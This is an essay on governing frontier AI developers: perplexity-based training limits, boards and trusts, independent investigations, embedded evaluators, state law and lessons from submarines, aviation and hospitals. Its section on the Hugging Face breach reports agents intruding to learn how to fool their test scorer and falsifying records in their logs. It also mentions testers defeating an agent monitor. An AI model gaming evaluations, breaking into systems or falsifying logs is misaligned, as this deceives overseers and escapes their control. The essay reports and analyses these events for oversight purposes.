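A limit that bound every company at once would remove the fear of falling behind competitors by stopping alone. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in which developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

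The level would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. The usual measure is:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A lower score means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports scores on text from OpenAI's own code that its models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a 37% chance, 0.76 means 47%, and 0.69 means about 50%.

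Perplexity is appealing as a threshold because developers can measure it during training, before anyone knows what the model can do. A threshold based on a particular ability, such as helping to make weapons, works only if someone has thought of the danger and built a test for it. But developers can't tell from perplexity which abilities will appear, and Pachocki concedes that reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

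Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the average score per token. If two models are equally uncertain about a passage, with a total score of 80, the one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.80 per token and the one that splits it into 120 scores 0.67. The second would appear to have passed Pachocki's range without predicting the text any better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and an outside body could test every model on the same text.

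Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to any word containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think further training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build something stronger despite the limit.

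Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods that went unused while the limit held. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They still think the proposal would help, because the time gained is valuable and developers could improve the standard later, but they would prefer it to cover research into better training methods as well.

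According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman supports the idea and hopes to pursue it through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Pachocki has not proposed a figure or start date for the first limit, and no other developer had agreed to the idea when OpenAI published it. Larsen and colleagues' support also depends on a reasonable third party judging whether companies comply, and Pachocki has not suggested who that should be.

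## Boards, trusts and outside inspectors

Someone outside the companies would need to judge whether they comply with common limits, and the promises each company makes on its own need the same check. Boards, trusts and outside inspectors can all do part of this work, but only if they have information that doesn't come solely from the executives they are checking, and enough expertise to understand it. They must also be independent, so that they don't suffer for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, and have a power they can realistically use.

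A board that can block a single release can respond to much smaller dangers than one that can only dismiss the chief executive. Suppose the board fears a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If dismissing the chief executive would cost $20 billion in upheaval, the board should do it only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 20 percentage points. If blocking a release would cost $200 million, a reduction of more than 0.2 points is enough to justify it.

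### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains. Sam Altman had helped design this arrangement to protect the company from market pressure. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

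Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes what reporters later learned about the board's reasons for firing Altman. He had allegedly led one director to believe, falsely, that another wanted Helen Toner, a third director, removed from the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives. The board shared almost none of this with staff.

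Nobody seriously disputed the OpenAI board's legal right to dismiss Altman. But Microsoft, the main investor, offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed. About 95% of the staff, many of whom had valuable shares at stake, signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. If everyone who signed had left, the directors would have controlled a company of about 40 people. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

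The outside directors were independent, since they owned no shares in OpenAI, but they were poorly informed. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They were also unprepared to use their power. They had no successor whom the staff would accept and were unwilling to publish evidence, so employees had to choose between supporting a leader they knew and believing an accusation without details.

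The crisis is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because the dispute was about Altman's honesty. If the directors had shown employees alarming test results, the employees might have sided with them. A later investigation concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board in March 2024. According to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer, employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

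### OpenAI's safety committee

Since October 2025 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the for-profit OpenAI Group by appointing and removing its directors. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even one permitted under OpenAI's own thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

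The committee can realistically use its power to halt a single release, but that power would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. The committee also relies on the company for much of its information, and most of the foundation's directors sit on the board of the company they oversee.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 sent the committee an open letter about their case. The company's research leaders replied publicly, relying on an internal investigation, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. A committee with its own investigators could have examined the dispute itself and told staff whether they had reason to be afraid.

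### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that this legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public. The company therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and gave them the power to choose directors.

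Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors. They now elect four of the seven. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can replace directors until a majority is willing to do so. It has little power over individual decisions, except that Anthropic needs its consent to justify going ahead by pointing to the danger from other companies.

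When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, so they can't force the company to go faster by replacing the board.

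Anthropic's arrangement protects its founders as well as its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have special voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. They could help to overrule the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. Giving employees this power might make Anthropic less careful, or more careful if they are more worried about the risks than the trustees are.

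The trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq rules on independence. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, and the trust's chair comes from global health. These people know how to run large organisations, but they would need their own technical advisers to challenge an argument that a model is safe. Mowshowitz similarly considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

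### Companies that one person controls

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it listed its shares. Their boards can advise the two men but can hardly overrule them. One possible advantage is that an owner who becomes convinced that a model could kill everyone can stop the work that day, while a large bureaucracy may carry on because nobody in it has the authority to change course.

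The main argument against individual control is that it makes companies' decisions more variable. Suppose one in ten potential leaders would take a reckless risk. If six companies are each run by one leader, chosen independently from this pool, there is a 47% chance that at least one company is reckless. If seven independent people from the same pool run each company by majority vote, the chance falls below 2%. Majority rule also makes unusually cautious companies rarer, but this doesn't cancel out the benefit, because one reckless company can endanger everyone and one cautious company can't stop the others.

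People who expect the industry to cause a disaster on its present course might still prefer variation, because it gives at least one company a chance to act differently. The benefit of shared control also depends on the leaders thinking independently. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and two of them are siblings. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their combined judgement is less reliable than that of two equally accurate people who think independently.

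Outside ratings offer weak evidence about how control of a company affects its safety. In December 2025, the expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. By summer 2026 OpenAI had fallen to a C, while Anthropic kept its C+. The companies controlled by one person, xAI and Meta, did worse in December, but they differ from the others in many ways, and people who insist on sole control may also be more willing to take risks.

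The graders are independent and know the subject, but they work mainly from published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A company can improve its grade by writing a better policy, whether or not its staff follow it. Someone has to go inside the company to check whether they do.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR and Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

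OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration between agents. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how good OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and remedies were. None of the seven questions covered what OpenAI's staff had known or decided.

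The investigators produced a better report because OpenAI extended their access. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, making six days in total. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages on the improvised message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They substantially expanded and revised the report after each return visit.

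OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The investigators could describe the general terms of their work and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. They reported no such removal, though OpenAI redacted some context about how the main model was trained and used. They changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

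Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. There was also far too much text for the investigators to read themselves, so they had AI agents analyse it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. These analyst agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators didn't notice the analyst agents telling any lies, but weren't confident they would have caught them.

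The inquiry still found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tests, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had successfully falsified, which is worrying for anyone who plans to oversee AI by reading its logs.

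Critics objected that no other industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI set the scope, could redact the report and will decide whether to invite the same people next time. It also benefits from having the investigation called independent. When California sued the company in November, its spokesperson cited the outside report as evidence of openness, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The investigators partly answered the objection by being candid about their terms, which helps readers judge how much to trust the findings, but readers still can't learn from the report what the investigators had agreed not to ask about.

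METR had already proposed a more ambitious system, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log all such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. Investigators would first establish what the agents did and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the training and check whether the company's planned fix would remove it.

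To investigate an incident, outside inspectors would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the bad behaviour disappears. According to The Decoder, METR's proposal calls for a narrower investigation first to establish basic facts, then allows weeks or months for a full one. Routine investigations would also stop companies from letting inspectors examine only the incidents that make them look good, as long as someone defines a serious incident in advance.

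### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit them, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

The companies then negotiated over what this meant. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors, a reasonable worry when the details of a training method may be both valuable and relevant to safety. But some of the remedies under discussion would hinder evaluation. If a company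 employee watches the evaluators work, staff may be less frank with them. If an evaluator embedded at one company can't work at another at the same time, the evaluator will have trouble comparing the two companies.

The resulting agreements vary widely. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

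| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people have office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a Risk Report | SecureBio has limited access and needs approval to publish |
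| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people have four months. OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reward training | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
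| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining models' internal workings | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised, and METR has shown it will publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic Risk Report that covers AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing such a finding,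 but it can't force the company to stop its work.

OpenAI's agreements give outside evaluators far less access than employees have. Mowshowitz notes that the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them much more. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it must balance access against security and confidentiality. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements because they involve capable organisations doing useful work and no law forced OpenAI to sign them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, is more dismissive.

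Letting the company choose the interviewees may be the most damaging limit. Suppose 5 people in a department of 100 know about a problem. An evaluator who interviews 20 people at random has a 68% chance of meeting at least one of them. If managers choose the 20, the chance could be zero, even without bad intent, because managers who haven't heard about the problem will suggest people who haven't either.

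Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic's first announced evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a company should assess it. Evaluators who refuse payment avoid this conflict but still need the company's permission to return.

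A limited inspection can still be valuable if the question is narrow. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had good reason to want these weaknesses found, and the testers didn't need to see all its secrets to find them. Inspectors need more independence when the question is whether executives ignored a warning.

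### What the law requires

Three sets of rules establish minimum standards for how companies govern themselves. One of them, the EU's code of practice, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | EU code of practice (2025) | California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) |
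|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company, with the resources to manage them | Publish and follow a safety framework, including how the company ensures that staff apply it | Largely the same as California |
| Risk reports | Report to the EU's AI Office before release, usually with an outside evaluation | Publish a report at release and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a report at release |
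| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Employees who speak out | Don't retaliate, and remind staff every year how to report concerns | Don't retaliate against safety staff, and give them an anonymous channel | No special protection, so general labour law applies |

California's act protects whistleblowing by employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large companies must give monthly updates to anyone who reports anonymously and quarterly updates to their directors.

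Outside evaluators are not on that list. According to The Indian Express, Tomek Korbak says OpenAI blamed his dismissal on his communications with METR, but he believes the company dismissed him for warning internally that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The act might protect such warnings if they met its standard of danger, but it offers much less protection to someone who tells an evaluator too much. Companies that invite evaluators in could fix this by writing down what staff may tell them and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

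California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes, based on The Tech Portal's figure for the company's latest quarter. The European Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which gives them a much stronger reason to comply.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, relying on older and broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him as blaming an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). No court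 has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

A judge has more power over a company than any evaluator does, but uses it slowly and usually after the harm is done. States also find it hard to get information from companies. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

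Shareholders can also sue directors, who can be personally liable under American corporate law if they act in bad faith by failing to oversee the company. *Accountability For Flawed Corporate Culture* (Hill and Shapira, 2025) describes three ways to show bad faith: the directors set up no system for monitoring a central risk, ignored clear warnings that the company was breaking the law, or knowingly approved a plan that put profit ahead of compliance. Without this liability, directors would have a reason to stay ignorant, since they benefit from the profits and could later say that nobody told them.

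After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, the company's directors argued that no record showed anyone had warned them about the aircraft's problems. The court held that the lack of a record could itself suggest they had failed in their duty. An AI company's directors therefore have a personal reason to ask about dangerous models and to keep minutes of the answers. But this duty mainly concerns lawbreaking, and a company can endanger the world with a training run that is legal.

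### One document for the law and another for the company

Legal duties can also encourage companies to produce paperwork that has little effect on their decisions. The bank Wells Fargo had an ethics programme and a misconduct hotline while its staff were opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Mowshowitz sees a related danger in AI companies' safety documents. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy but wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and he takes this as proof that it will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI similarly has a Frontier Governance Framework beside its Preparedness Framework.

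Because SB 53 requires companies to follow the framework they publish under it, a careful lawyer will leave out anything the company might fail to do. More ambitious promises go into a separate voluntary policy, which the company can weaken without changing its legal framework. Anthropic's former promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did was in its voluntary policy.

Having two documents can be useful, because if every promise created a legal risk, companies would promise less and outsiders would lose a standard to hold them to. But staff need to know which document to follow when the two conflict, and readers need to know which promises are legally enforceable. A company could publish a list of the differences. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the company's practices as well as its models, so METR could also check whether staff follow the stricter document when doing so takes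 more time.

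## What hospitals, submarines and aviation show about changing an organisation

An inspector can find that staff are ignoring a safety rule, but somebody inside the company still has to get them to follow it. Other dangerous industries have worked on this problem for decades. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, argued when he resigned in October 2026 that AI companies should learn from these industries.

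### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that he led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He objected to their method, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". The company releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

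Robinson accepts that the method worked well for chatbots. But in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he says that agents that act in the world need far more redundancy, meaning backups that catch a mistake before it does harm. Because aviation has such backups, a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. Robinson thinks AI companies have nothing comparable.

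People in other industries know how to build such systems, but Robinson reports having met no colleague at OpenAI who came from those industries. OpenAI employs thousands of people, so some may work there whom he never met. Still, he worked on safety there for years and would probably have met any who had much influence.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its best evidence was that it had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026). But most of these measures came after the Hugging Face breach, which fits Robinson's description of a company that improves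 its safeguards after they fail.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that aviation and nuclear engineering, the industries in Robinson's comparison, learned from disasters that killed thousands of people. Robinson wants AI companies to achieve "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*), which neither industry managed. AI companies would have to use lessons that others learned from accidents to prevent a kind of accident that has never happened.

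### High-reliability organisations

A high-reliability organisation runs a complex and dangerous operation with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying several of them, including American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew on this work in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), which sets out five principles:

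- Preoccupation with failure means treating small lapses as warnings. A seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson once reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted all the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day they commended the seaman at a formal ceremony.
- Reluctance to simplify means distrusting labels that make a problem look familiar. NASA sorted faults into "in-family" and "out-of-family", which helped managers to dismiss the damage to Columbia. Weick and Sutcliffe recommend that people from varied backgrounds discuss a fault at length, and that the organisation regularly re-examines its categories.
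- Sensitivity to operations means watching the work as it happens. While planes are landing on a carrier, officers overlook the deck and the crew talk constantly over several channels, so somebody is likely to notice when events depart from the plan.
- Commitment to resilience means preparing to contain failures as well as prevent them. Operators at American nuclear plants spend roughly one week in six in training, and rehearse emergencies in a simulator.
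- Deference to expertise means that whoever knows most about a problem decides what to do, whatever their rank. The most junior sailor on a carrier's deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first.

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good safety records and described how those organisations worked. They did not compare them with similar organisations that had bad records, so they couldn't tell which habits prevented accidents. Aircraft carriers also have large crews and thousands of landings to practise on.

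People can easily mistake an organisation's good character for high reliability. An acquaintance once told Raymond Arnold that Lightcone Infrastructure, where Arnold worked, was sound enough to develop advanced AI. Arnold disagreed. Lightcone runs an internet forum, works fast, and had once broken the forum's front page with faulty code. Working fast is reasonable for a forum, but Lightcone's staff would have to change their culture a great deal before anyone should trust them with something dangerous.

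### Perrow's and Sagan's doubts

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that good habits can't make every system safe. In some systems the parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. People on the spot need the freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation can't fully have both.

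Redundancy doesn't remove the problem, because every backup adds complexity. Engineers had added a metal plate to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure. In 1966 it came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Suppose a safeguard fails one time in 100. If a company adds a second, equally reliable and fully independent safeguard, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if connecting the second safeguard creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling both, the total chance of losing both is about 1 in 900. That is about a ninth of the risk with one safeguard, but eleven times the risk the company believes it has. The internal service that OpenAI's isolated test computers could reach was a connection of this kind.

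Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the United States had kept thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or war. Sagan found that the country had come closer to such a disaster than its record suggested.

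During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. This set off alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault sounded the alarm for war, and pilots were already taxiing nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

In another case, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a backup, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

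Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that officials often explained away near misses, so the organisations learned little from them. Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that something stopped each of these events before it became a disaster. The dispute is hard to settle for the same reason that sixty quiet releases are weak evidence about the next one. But Perrow's practical conclusion matters for AI. He thought society should give up a technology if it will have accidents whatever its operators do and a single accident would be intolerable. He put nuclear weapons and nuclear power in that category.

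### Submarines

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last refit, the shipyard had tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the submarine, and found 14% below standard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were faulty.

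By the end of the year the Navy had issued the requirements for a new programme, SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that let a flooding submarine recover. For each of these parts, the shipyard must have evidence that others can check, such as a measurement or a test result. A signature from someone who believes the work is sound isn't enough. If the record is missing, the Navy won't certify the part, even if it is probably fine.

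SUBSAFE also divides authority. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group audits the work. An AI company with the same structure would not let the executive who wants to launch a model decide what evidence of safety is good enough.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which it had not yet certified under SUBSAFE. At the old rate it would have lost about 21. That comparison overstates the improvement, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats. Only three of the 16 came after the Second World War, and at that slower rate the Navy would have lost about ten since 1963.

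The difference between ten and one is too large to be explained by luck, although designs, navigation and training also improved over the same period. A 2005 accident provides some direct evidence for SUBSAFE. USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed and one sailor died, but the hull held and the crew brought the submarine home.

### Aircraft crews

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Other crew members mentioned that fuel was running low, but not forcefully enough to make the captain land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

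After this and similar accidents, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains captains to ask for information and junior crew to state their concerns plainly. United began its programme in 1981. Crews practise together in simulators. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of such training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better in simulated flights, but the studies couldn't establish whether it prevented crashes, because crashes are too rare and airlines also gained better aircraft and warning systems over the same decades. AI companies would have the same difficulty, but they could at least test whether training changes what people do in a rehearsed emergency.

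The aviation industry also learned to share reports of near misses. In autumn 1974 a United crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misread their instructions and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from the crews of every airline. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Pilots can trust NASA with these reports more easily because it doesn't regulate airlines.

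### The surgical checklist

Surgeons borrowed from aviation too. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments, and surgical teams go through it aloud at three points in an operation. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell by nearly half in hospitals that introduced it. Many countries adopted the checklist, but David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no clear benefit when they studied nearly every hospital in Ontario that performed surgery. A study of a training programme in American veterans' hospitals (Julia Neily and colleagues, 2010) and a randomised trial in Norway (Arvid Haugen and colleagues, 2015) help to explain the difference.

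| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes | 8 hospitals in 8 countries, 7,688 patients, before and after the checklist | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach | 101 hospitals, about 216,000 operations, three months before and after | Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both |
| Neily | 74 hospitals that had trained their surgical teams, compared with 34 that had not yet done so | Deaths fell by 18% in the trained group and 7% in the other |
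| Haugen | 2 hospitals, 4,475 operations, with departments starting the checklist in random order | Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which chance could explain |

Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, and the staff knew that researchers were watching, so their figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The Ontario study is much larger, and its margin of error runs from 20% fewer deaths to 3% more, which rules out the halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues found but not a smaller reduction.

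Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used the checklist, and reported using it almost every time. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations it calls for. When Sharon Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations in five British hospitals, teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87% and the final check in 9%.

The veterans' hospitals prepared for two months, closed their operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists could train together, and then received a year of coaching. The checklist was only one part of the change. The effect was much smaller than the one that made the checklist famous, but the study covered many ordinary hospitals and had a comparison group.

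### The Genesis hospitals

Arnold looked for evidence that a whole organisation can become highly reliable, and found a report from Genesis Health System, an Iowa-based system serving five hospitals. A graph in the report shows Genesis's "serious safety event rate" falling over eight years of changes to management and culture. The report was vague about what the rate measured, and Arnold assumed that the graph was exaggerated and confused, but still used it to argue that AI companies should start changing immediately.

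Hospitals that use this measure usually count departures from good practice that seriously harmed a patient, relative to the number of days patients spend in hospital. An event is counted only if staff report it and someone decides that it qualifies. A low count can therefore mean that people are keeping quiet, as Edmondson found in nursing units. Genesis also had an interest in showing progress, and it had no comparison group.

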